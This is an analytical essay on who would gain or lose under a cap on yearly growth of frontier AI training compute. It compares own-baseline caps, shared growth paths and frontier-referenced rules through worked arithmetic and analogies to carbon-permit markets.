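# Who gains and who loses under a cap on the yearly growth of frontier AI training compute

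## What a cap on yearly compute growth is and who has proposed one

A growth cap on training compute limits the percentage by which the largest AI training runs may grow each year. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Under a 50% cap, if the largest run allowed this year used 100 units of compute, the limit would be 150 next year and 225 the year after. No such cap appears to be in force anywhere, so any account of who would gain or lose has to rely on arithmetic, measured industry trends and argument. The material comes mainly from two proposals, a target that a writer on the forum LessWrong set out in 2023 and a much looser limit in a policy scenario of July 2026.

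### Training compute and its growth

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because such figures are unwieldy, people who study compute count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth of r OOMs a year multiplies compute by 10^r each year, so compute doubles every 0.301/r years, where 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of 2. For example, growth of 0.2 OOMs a year is about 58% a year, which doubles compute every 18 months.

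"Frontier" can mean the largest training run at a given date or the most capable model at that date. The largest run usually produces the most capable model, but better training methods (algorithmic progress) give the same capability for less compute, so a smaller run can produce a better model than an older, larger one. A plain growth cap limits only the size of runs.

Without a cap, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of 5 November 2026. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year, which it attributes mostly to higher spending and less to better hardware. The recent figures fit that explanation. Training costs rise 3.5x a year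 and chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, which together give growth of close to 5x.

A cap takes away only the growth that would otherwise have happened, so its effect depends on whether this pace holds. Some of the past growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027 on current trends. Without longer runs, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. The supply of chips may also limit growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown, but Epoch AI expects that once the top companies hold a much larger share of that total, their growth will depend more directly on how many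 chips the world makes. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter currently grows 2.5x a year. That is perhaps the better guess at where unregulated growth would settle, and it is still well above 58%.

Compute attracts regulators because chips are physical objects that they can count. People can easily copy data and algorithms, the other main inputs to a model, and move them without leaving much trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's essay on a plan for the United States and China to slow AI together, says that only a few companies can design AI chips, only a few factories can produce them, and most of the finished chips sit in data centres the size of small cities that draw entire power plants' worth of electricity. The plan's makers estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising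 an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that a country could declare at about 99%, and the cost of verification hardware at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

These estimates come from people who want an agreement, and they concern where the chips are. A cap on individual training runs depends on knowing how much of a data centre's capacity went into one model. That is harder to measure because an inspector needs monitoring equipment inside the building, which Alexander thinks would take one to two years to get ready.

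A cap on training compute would also leave out inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, which is much of what the same chips do. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on a market in allowances for AI computation, estimates that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the paper's figure for OpenAI's traffic, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, more than it took to train Grok 4. A developer whose training runs had hit the cap could still buy any number of chips for inference.

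### The 0.2 OOMs target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, proposes that humanity hold the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 until 2050. The compute researcher Jaime Sevilla suggested the number. The proposal is modelled on the Paris Agreement's 2°C climate target, because a single number can give governments, companies and individuals something to agree on before they agree about policies, or even about reasons. The post therefore offers no enforcement mechanism and no official justification, and when commenters objected that nobody could enforce such a limit, the author answered that it was a target and not a policy. The rate matches the growth of training runs before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. The author also argued that faster growth would bring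 little benefit, because an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

The limit itself is one line of algebra. In year Y, the base-ten logarithm of the largest permitted run is

24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

That formula allows 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 10²⁶ in 2032, a hundredfold rise each decade. Developers had already exceeded the limit when the post appeared. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have been allowed until March 2029, and Grok 4 would not be allowed until the middle of 2035. The author chose 1 January 2022 as the starting date, rather than the date of a future agreement, so that nobody could get a looser limit by stalling the talks. Frontier compute was then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The rate is now 0.7, so compute grows as much in one year as the target would allow in three and a half.

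The post suggests counting a run's compute with a measure called the effective training footprint, but leaves this measure out of the target's wording. If a developer trains an existing model further, the new model's footprint includes the compute used for the old one. If a developer joins several models into one system, their footprints add up. And if a major new method cuts the compute needed for a given test score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with that method rises by the same factor. So if such methods improved by more than 58% a year, the raw compute that a developer could legally use would have to shrink. A commenter proposed capping the yearly improvement on a set of benchmarks instead. A reply compared this to the way economists measure inflation with a basket of goods, with the compute limit adjusted as the basket moved. The commenter later saw a weakness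 in the proposal, because developers would have a reason to branch out into problems that the basket did not yet cover.

The most substantial objection in the comments was that a cap holding training to the pace of hardware would leave a compute overhang, a large amount of computing power that no legal training run may use. AI has been growing from a small share of the world's computing to a large one, so its compute has grown faster than computing in general. Under such a cap that shift would never finish, and a single defector could use the overhang to build something far stronger than the permitted frontier. The reader who raised this thought the limit should sit slightly above Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, to slow growth while letting the gap close gradually. Someone replied that a doubling every 18 months is already faster than Moore's law,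 and the reader accepted the point. Another participant doubted that the overhang was decisive, since stopping defectors might be easier than solving alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) in a very short time.

Current figures make the objection stronger than it appeared in that exchange. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar improves by 0.17 OOMs a year, slightly below a cap of 0.2. But the world's compute also grows because buyers spend more, and sales measured in computing power grow by 0.40 OOMs a year. If the total stock eventually grows at that rate too, the ratio of the world's AI compute to the largest legal training run will rise by 0.2 OOMs a year, or tenfold every five years. Most of those chips would be running inference, but whoever controlled them could use them for training instead.

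Under the target, training compute would grow 58% a year. If each dollar also bought 49% more compute each year, the cost of matching the largest permitted run would rise only about 6% a year in constant dollars, compared with growth of 3.5x a year on the recent trend.

### The 4x cap in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposed a very different growth cap in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The group offers its year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development under mutual inspection, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give this scenario, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance.

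In the scenario, AI systems and robots do much of the building. The participating countries confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones and use tradable permits to limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to 4x a year. The American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick. (The largest known data centre today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million, by Epoch AI's estimate.) Demand for permits exceeds supply by so much that the right to one robot costs on the order of $200,000. Proceeds from the scheme pay for a citizens' dividend, since few people have jobs by then. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, rather than the two doublings the scenario gives for compute. Their sentence follows a figure for GDP, so they may mean economic output.

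This cap applies to a country's total stock of chips and robots rather than to a single training run. A country could comply and still let its largest run grow 5x a year by giving that run a rising share of the chips. If the run began with 1% of the chips, this could continue for about twenty years before it used them all. Plan A restrains the models through a separate ceiling on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten explains that the two governments raise this ceiling at the same rate, then hold it in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts.

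The 4x limit is also meant to keep one country from outgrowing the rest. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows 150% a year and the Chinese economy grows 100%, so after ten years the American economy has grown by a factor of nine relative to the Chinese. The cap would not bind at today's rates, because sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year.

| | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
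|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute (measured) | 5x | 0.7 | 5.2 months |
| Stock of compute and robots in AI 2040 (proposed cap) | 4x | 0.6 | 6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold (measured) | 2.5x | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Largest training run under the 2023 target (proposed cap) | 1.58x | 0.2 | 18 months |
| Chip performance per dollar (measured) | 1.49x | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

Plan A also has the overhang problem. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement collapsed after some years, the race would resume with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. He proposes that data centres built after the deal be destroyed if it breaks down. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithmic progress continue, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. That would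 leave fewer chips for anyone to seize, and it would be a much tighter limit than 4x.

### Policy in December 2026

Leading developers and legislators now call for limits on AI, but not for limits that rise by a yearly percentage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a waiting period, while Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar favor limits on capability or fixed thresholds. Even Kokotajlo's list of nearer-term measures, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, has no growth cap. It does include a compute budget that might require a company to keep 80% of its compute for serving customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Once a company had reached the 20% limit, its research compute could grow only as fast as its total compute.

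### Four kinds of developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have the largest training runs or the most capable models. A limit on the largest runs affects them first, but it may still protect their lead if it restricts the companies behind them just as much.

A fast follower is some months behind the leaders and has the money and skill to catch up. Its prospects depend on whether the rule lets it grow faster than them for a while and on how much it can learn from them. It could learn from them through distillation, for example, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

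New entrants are developers with no large training run on record. They can be start-ups, rich companies or governments. The wording of a cap matters a great deal to them, because a cap that limits growth to a percentage of a developer's own previous run would allow them very little compute.

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. This group overlaps with the others. DeepSeek, for example, is a Chinese follower that publishes its weights. Open weights make training compute harder to count because someone else can continue training where the publisher stopped. Under the effective training footprint, the total for the resulting model would include all of the publisher's compute as well as the compute added later.

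### Three families of rule

Growth caps set a yearly percentage but apply it to different baselines. An own-baseline cap applies it to each developer's largest previous run. A shared growth path sets one limit for all developers, which starts at the frontier on a fixed date and rises by the set percentage each year. The 0.2 OOMs target is a shared growth path that starts in 2022.

An absolute ceiling is a limit on compute or capability that stays fixed until regulators or the parties to an agreement change it. Plan A's limit on model capabilities is an absolute ceiling because it rises only when the US and Chinese governments raise it together.

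Frontier-referenced rules set a limit or a duty relative to the current frontier, for example by forbidding any model that exceeds the best existing one by more than a stated margin. The limit rises only as fast as the leading developers advance, so a company planning a data centre for 2030 could not look up its allowance in advance. The 2023 LessWrong post, by contrast, lists the permitted FLOP for every year to 2050.

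## How the starting point of the percentage decides who can grow

A growth cap of 58% a year can let a company train one of the world's largest models or almost nothing, depending on the run to which regulators apply the 58%. Let C_i(t) stand for the largest training run that developer i carries out t years after the cap begins, g for the permitted yearly growth, and F(0) for the frontier (the largest run) at the start. An own-baseline cap is

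C_i(t) ≤ C_i(0) × (1 + g)^t.

A shared growth path replaces C_i(0) with F(0):

C_i(t) ≤ F(0) × (1 + g)^t.

Carbon markets have long used own baselines through grandfathering, which gives firms rights in proportion to their past use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* writes the rule as A = γ × H, where A is a firm's allowance, H is its historical emissions and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the allowance over time. An own-baseline growth cap is the same rule with γ above 1, so carbon markets are the best available evidence on how firms behave when past use decides future rights. The parallel is limited because firms in a carbon market can buy each other's allowances, while neither formula above lets a developer buy another's right to grow.

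### Four developers and one percentage

An illustrative industry has four developers. The leader's largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The largest runs of the other three used 10²⁶ FLOP for a fast follower, 5 × 10²⁵ for a developer that publishes its weights, and 10²⁴ for a small entrant. The cap limits growth to 58% a year, as in the 0.2 OOMs target, and each developer uses as much compute as the rule and its own resources allow.

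If each developer's limit is based on its own baseline, every limit grows by a factor of 1.58⁵, or 9.8, in five years. The leader may then use 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the follower 9.8 × 10²⁶. The leader's limit always stays five times the follower's, but the absolute gap between them grows almost tenfold, from 4 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. After five years, the open-weight developer's limit is still slightly below the compute the leader used for a run it finished before the cap began.

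Slower growth also lengthens a follower's delay, even when the ratio between its compute and the leader's stays constant. At the recent pace of 5x a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute needs one year to reach the size of the leader's present training run. At 58% a year, it needs 3.5 years. The small entrant's delay rises from 3.9 years to 13.6. Every lag in compute becomes 3.5 times as long (ln 5 divided by ln 1.58), although better training methods could still shorten the lag in model capabilities.

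The shared path treats the leader exactly as before, because the leader's own run is the frontier at the start. Everyone else gains room. On the first day the follower may train a run five times its previous largest, the open-weight developer ten times and the small entrant 500 times. How quickly they use that room depends on money and chips. If a developer's runs grow 4x a year, a little slower than the frontier has been growing, it reaches the path when C_i(0) × 4^t equals F(0) × 1.58^t. Solving for t gives

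t = ln(F(0) / C_i(0)) / ln(4 / 1.58).

The follower would catch up in 1.7 years, the open-weight developer in 2.5 and the entrant in 6.7. The entrant's figure is the least reliable, because by then the path stands at about 10²⁸ FLOP and the entrant would have multiplied its compute more than ten thousand times. The results also depend heavily on the assumed growth of 4x a year. At 2.5x a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing, the catch-up times double to 3.5, 5.0 and 13.5 years.

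Nothing in a shared path limits the speed of catching up. A follower with enough chips could make its fivefold jump in a single run. Regulators who worry about sudden jumps as well as about size could let developers below the path grow, but at no more than a second, faster rate h:

C_i(t) ≤ the smaller of F(0) × (1 + g)^t and C_i(0) × (1 + h)^t.

The catch-up time is then at least ln(F(0) / C_i(0)) / ln((1 + h) / (1 + g)), however rich the developer is. If h is 300% (4x a year), the follower needs at least 1.7 years to catch up. If h is 100%, the minimum is 6.8 years for the follower, 9.8 for the open-weight developer and 26 for the entrant. As h falls towards g, the minimum wait grows without limit and the rule turns into an own-baseline cap, while as h rises, the rule approaches a plain shared path. Negotiators who had agreed on the headline 58% would therefore still have to settle most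 of the distributional question.

| Illustrative developer | Largest run at the start (FLOP) | Own-baseline limit after five years | Shared-path limit after five years | Years to reach the path at 4x a year | Years to reach the path at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| Fast follower | 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Open-weight developer | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 | 5.0 |
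| Small entrant | 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 6.7 | 13.5 |

### Developers with no past run

The own-baseline formula doesn't work for a company that has never trained a model. If C_i(0) is zero, a 58% increase leaves the company's limit at zero every year. If regulators define growth as this year's run divided by last year's, the ratio is undefined, because it divides by zero. The cap therefore needs a separate rule for newcomers, and that rule determines whether they can enter the market.

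Emissions markets have dealt with the same problem in opposite ways. The American sulphur dioxide programme let plants that closed keep their permits and gave none to new plants, while the European carbon market gave allowances to new plants and took them away from plants that closed.

For training compute the simplest repair is a minimum allowance m, which any developer may use whatever its record:

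C_i(t) ≤ the larger of C_i(0) and m, multiplied by (1 + g)^t.

Suppose m is 10²⁵ FLOP. The small entrant can now train a run ten times as large as its previous largest, and a company with no record can train one of the same size. But even if the minimum grows at the same rate as the cap, the leader's limit will always be fifty times theirs. If the minimum does not grow, after five years the leader could use about 490 times as much compute as a newcomer, close to the ratio of 500 that the minimum was meant to reduce. If m instead equals the frontier at the start, every developer has the same limit, and the own-baseline cap becomes a shared path.

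A minimum helps newcomers more when regulators combine it with the faster rate h. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, a newcomer growing 4x a year would reach the path in 4.2 years, though it would still have to pay for the runs.

Other methods need no past baseline. The permits for compute and robots in *AI 2040: Plan A* go to the highest bidder, so a new company can buy as many as an old one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats that scheme as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots plus a basic income, and points out that a narrow group of owners still holds the machines. An auction favors companies with the most money instead of those with a long record, but at today's frontier the same few companies have both.

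Regulators most often give away carbon allowances through benchmarking. As *AI Cap-and-Trade* explains, they multiply a firm's current output by a standard for efficient production, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. A new steelworks earns an allowance because it has output, but a training run has no comparable output until the model exists, and by then the developer has already used the compute.

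### How developers would try to raise the base

Basing future rights on past use, known as grandfathering, gives firms that expect the rule a reason to use more beforehand. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) examines this problem for pollution, water and fishing. For example, a farmer who expects future water rights to depend on current pumping will pump more than is profitable today. To estimate the size of the effect, the paper simulates a market in high-seas fishing rights using satellite tracking data from 4,898 fishing firms. Expecting grandfathering left the simulated firms with fewer fish and lower welfare than having no regulation. Because no such market exists, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

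Developers would probably be more tempted than farmers to inflate their baseline, because training for longer than planned at least produces a somewhat better model, while overpumping produces water the farmer does not need. A wasteful run would also raise the baseline as much as an efficient one with the same FLOP count. If the illustrative leader stretched its last uncapped run from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, it would double its limit in every future year, but it could not use those chips to serve customers during the extra months of training.

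A faster rate for followers weakens this incentive without removing it. With h at 300%, a follower that doubles its starting run reaches the path nine months sooner, and after that the padding is worth nothing. On a shared path only the frontier run counts, and a leader that inflates it raises the limit for all its rivals too. (Rules that keep observing the frontier after the start invite a different kind of manipulation.)

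Stalling the talks raises the eventual limit under either base. During the talks, the frontier grows 5x a year instead of the 1.58x the cap would allow, so each year of delay raises the limit by a factor of 3.2, equal to two and a half years of permitted growth. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* starts its cap from a past date for this reason.

Regulators elsewhere have based allowances on use before a past date, and Costello and Grainger doubt that this will keep working. Firms now expect permit markets and may have inflated their use well before any date a regulator picks, and often nobody measured past use. Regulators also do not always choose a date before the announcement. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001, then handed out permits in 2005 based on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have encouraged firms to emit more in those years.

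These doubts also apply to AI. Outsiders' figures for past training runs are mostly estimates. People have publicly discussed yearly limits on compute growth since 2023, so a baseline date that no developer could have anticipated would have to fall before then. At the start of 2022, the frontier was about 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the small entrant's run in the example. Any company founded since then would have no baseline.

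Starting a shared path at a past date has another drawback, which is that it can protect existing models from competition. Suppose the illustrative path began two years ago, when a frontier growing 5x a year would have been at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The path would allow 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, a tenth of the compute in the leader's existing run, and would take another five years to reach that run's level. If the leader may keep selling its existing model, no rival could legally match that model's training compute during those five years.

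One commenter on the 2023 proposal objected that everyone who had not already built a model like GPT-4 would have to accept being a "2nd-class" entity until 2029, which made adoption much less likely. The commenter wanted the cap to start from the present frontier. Someone answered that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. The reply was that those powers could threaten embargo or invasion, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no means of enforcing a monopoly. The objection seems right to judge a past starting date by who gets to keep which models. A cap that starts from a past date is fair to newcomers only if the leaders also have to withdraw their models that exceed it, and that makes the leaders much less likely to agree.

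### Using the allowance or losing it

The own-baseline formula above fixes the base once. Regulators could instead update it every year, so that next year's limit is 1.58 times the developer's largest run so far. The two versions give the same limits as long as a developer grows at the full rate. If it skips one year's growth, its limit in every later year is 37% lower under the moving base than under the fixed one. A moving base therefore gives a developer a reason to train at the limit whether or not it needs the model.

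*Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency* (Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats, 2005) found that most American emissions trading programmes allocated allowances from a historical baseline for up to thirty years, while the European plans allocated them first for three years and then for five. In Europe, the prospect of a new baseline gave firms perverse incentives in how they ran their plants and where they invested. IETA (2023), the emissions-trading industry's association, says that a company that cuts its emissions early may also lower its own baseline and receive fewer allowances as a result.

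Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January to improve security and alignment. If that run was to have set Anthropic's record for 2026, a six-week delay would make the company lose a full year of growth under a moving base that regulators updated each New Year. If the limit rose daily instead, Anthropic would lose about 5%.

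A rule that punishes restraint is especially awkward because restraint by one company already achieves little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model of competing AI labs, that when one lab slows to the pace best for all the labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way.

*Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, offers some contrary evidence on moving bases. It starts from Böhringer and Lange's earlier result that a closed market with a fixed number of firms can reach the efficient outcome even if the base year keeps moving. It then finds that moving and fixed bases have surprisingly similar effects on whether firms enter or leave. But a closed market has a fixed total, so if every firm inflates its emissions to get a larger share, the price of permits rises and discourages them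 from doing so. A training cap based on each developer's own baseline has no fixed total or permit price, so a developer can inflate its base without taking anything from the others or facing a rising price that would discourage it.

Fixing the base once avoids the penalty but lets developers save up unused growth. A developer that waited three years could then make a fourfold jump in one run, which a yearly cap is meant to prevent. Regulators could let unused growth carry over for only a year or so, which would cover a delay like Anthropic's without allowing much of a jump.

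### Buying a record and splitting a company

When each company has its own baseline, a training record becomes an asset that other companies may want to buy. A rich company with the small entrant's record of 10²⁴ FLOP could buy the follower and acquire a baseline a hundred times larger, equal to ten years of permitted growth. It may have little interest in the follower's staff or products. Regulators could cancel a record when its owner changes, but then ordinary takeovers would also destroy the right to train.

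They must also decide what happens when both merging companies have records. If the merged company may add the records together, the leader can buy the follower and raise its own baseline from 5 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest run in the world could grow faster than the cap is meant to allow. If the merged company keeps only the larger record, the purchase doesn't raise the leader's baseline. Free trade in allowances for single runs would create a similar problem, because a developer that pooled several rivals' allowances could train a larger model than the cap would let any of them train alone. Carbon markets avoid this problem because what matters there is total emissions, which trading leaves unchanged.

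Minimum allowances give companies a reason to split up rather than merge. A company that divides into ten laboratories gets ten minimum allowances of 10²⁵ FLOP each, but ten runs of that size do not add up to one 10²⁶ FLOP model. The laboratories could train a single model in turn, but under the effective training footprint the earlier compute would still count against the limit. The greater risk is that companies combine the two loopholes. If merging companies may add their records together, fifty shell companies that each use their minimum once can merge into one with a baseline of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to the leader's.

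Most of this gap would close if a merged company kept only the larger record and companies under common control shared one minimum. Control is harder to define when an investor owns part of several developers. A shared path needs neither provision, since buying a rival or splitting in two doesn't change the limit on a single run.

### Whether an equal rule has equal effects

Advocates of compute limits often defend them as even-handed. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, argues that a compute-based slowdown "would apply to all frontier companies equally". The post makes this point about government power, comparing compute rules with a system in which outside assessors judge how dangerous each company is. A hostile government could pressure those assessors to punish a company it disliked. Under a compute rule, a company might still bribe officials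 to ignore violations, but such corruption is easier to catch because the rule depends less on anyone's judgement.

This is a good argument against leaving decisions to officials case by case. It is weaker for growth caps than for the rules in the post, because somebody has to choose the base for a growth cap. Suppose the illustrative leader finished its run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December and had never before exceeded 10²⁶. An own-baseline cap dated 1 January would give it five times the limit of one dated the previous 1 November. A government could therefore hurt that one company by choosing the earlier date, without naming it or giving it a different percentage from the others.

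Rules that treat companies equally in the group's sense can still affect them unequally. The post proposes that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. If the leader owns five times as many chips as the follower, its 5% is also five times as large. The proposal therefore preserves the ratio between them, as does a cap measured from each company's own baseline.

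How much capability research a company is allowed also depends on customer demand. Suppose two companies have 100 units of compute each, but one can sell only 40 units to outside customers. To keep outside use at 70% of the compute it runs, that company can run only 57 units, of which about 3 can go to capability research. Its rival has enough customers to run all 100 units and can use 5. The weaker company is therefore allowed about two fifths less capability research, unless it cuts its prices until customers buy enough for it to run all its compute.

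In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize under a rule that sets the same research share for all of them. The rule doesn't change any lab's chance of the prize, because the labs arrive together. In an illustrative scenario, it lengthens the dangerous period of AI-driven research from 18 months to 69. The rule is neutral because the model treats the labs as alike. If the labs were unequal, an equal share would preserve the inequality. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a leader with five times its follower's compute would still work about 2.2 times as fast at the same level of capability.

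An own-baseline cap preserves the developers' relative positions, which makes it attractive to whoever is ahead. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf, a critic of letting the industry regulate itself, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently ahead. Amodei himself says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy of pulling rivals towards safer practices works better when it leads. None of this shows bad faith, but a leader can support an own-baseline cap without giving up its lead.

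An equal percentage also restricts most whoever would have grown fastest. The leader, which would grow 5x a year without a cap, ends the first year with 3.2 times less training compute than it would have had. For a well-funded entrant that could have gone from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in that year, the reduction is 63 times. On a shared path, by contrast, the limit restricts only the leader at first. If the others grow 4x a year, the follower reaches the limit after 1.7 years. After two and a half years, the leader, the follower and the open-weight developer would all be training models with about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

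## Developers already at the frontier

A leading developer may be ahead because it has more chips, better training methods or more paying customers, and a cap on the largest training run affects each of these advantages differently. A company that leads because it has more chips loses the most, while a lead in training methods may last longer than it would without the cap.

Most leading companies have some of all three, and their leads are short. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In a September 2026 newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them, but Google has released four Gemini 4 models since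 mid-October.

### Chips, methods and customers

Suppose that two developers have equally good methods and one owns five times as many chips. Without a cap, it can train a model with five times the compute in the same time. On a shared growth path both may train only up to the same limit, so the extra chips merely let the richer company finish sooner. If the work divides perfectly, a run that takes the smaller company five months takes the larger one a single month. The larger company can release its model earlier, or train several versions and keep the best, but it can no longer train a bigger one. (An own-baseline cap, by contrast, would preserve the ratio between their runs.)

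A lead in methods lasts longer under a cap. If a developer's methods get three times as much out of each operation, a rival with ordinary methods needs three times the compute to match its model. At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, the rival's training runs would grow that much in about eight months. Under a cap of 58% a year, they would take 2.4 years. If both companies are already training at a shared limit, the rival cannot make up the difference with more compute and has to find or copy better methods.

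Customers and revenue are a third kind of lead. Under a 58% cap, the cost of the largest permitted run would rise by only about 6% a year, so a company with strong sales could keep training at the limit without raising much new money. Karpf notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. A company with strong sales could also get through a slow period more easily than one that needs each new model to attract investors. But it could not use its revenue to buy a larger run than its rivals', and customers might leave if the rivals' models became just as good.

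### Compute that a single-run cap does not count

The best model at a given time need not be the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pretraining run, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused more on later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. At the time, this improved models with less compute than expanding pretraining further would have. A cap set at GPT-4.5's training compute would therefore probably still have allowed OpenAI to train GPT-5, the better model.

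Epoch AI did not expect this to last and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. A growth cap could have little effect on leading developers while they are finding ways to improve their models with less training compute, then become a serious constraint once they stop finding them.

Final training runs also use only a small part of a leading company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Only a minority of the research compute went into the final training runs of released models. If that share was a fifth, or $1 billion, a cap that halved those runs would have freed $500 million of compute, 7% of the total, that OpenAI could have used for other research. The proportions may have changed since 2024, but much of the company's research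 would still fall outside the cap.

Experiments are the largest part of that research. Developers use them to find better methods, so a company with spare chips can gain an algorithmic lead even if its final runs stop growing. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is a small example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

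Whether reinforcement learning counts depends on the wording of the cap. If a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, a cap on pretraining covers half of the total. A regulator monitoring the chips from outside may mistake much of the rest for serving customers, because it consists of running the model to produce attempts at tasks.

Synthetic data, or training material written by another model, raises the same difficulty. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write ten trillion tokens. Generating ten versions of each text and keeping the best would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two fifths of the compute used to train Grok 4, and all of this would happen before the capped run began.

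The AI Futures Project worries that a company could stockpile data before a limit took effect, or pay an outside firm to generate data and send back the best results. A company could also train on records of its customers' use, which would favor the company with the most customers. The group tentatively proposes banning frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, with auditors inside the companies and protection for whistleblowers.

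Inference also matters because a model often gives better answers when it can spend more compute on each one. It is also used to do a growing share of AI research. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts news commentary, the evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. If it is roughly right, the chips that run a leader's existing models are helping to build the next one, and a cap on single training runs would not limit their use.

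Under the cap, a leader with many chips loses its ability to train the largest model but keeps its advantage in experiments, data and automated research, which the cap does not cover. That advantage makes up for much of the loss.

### A limit on all research compute

Regulators could instead limit the total compute a developer uses for research in a year, including experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and final training runs. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, such a limit would have covered about $5 billion of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024.

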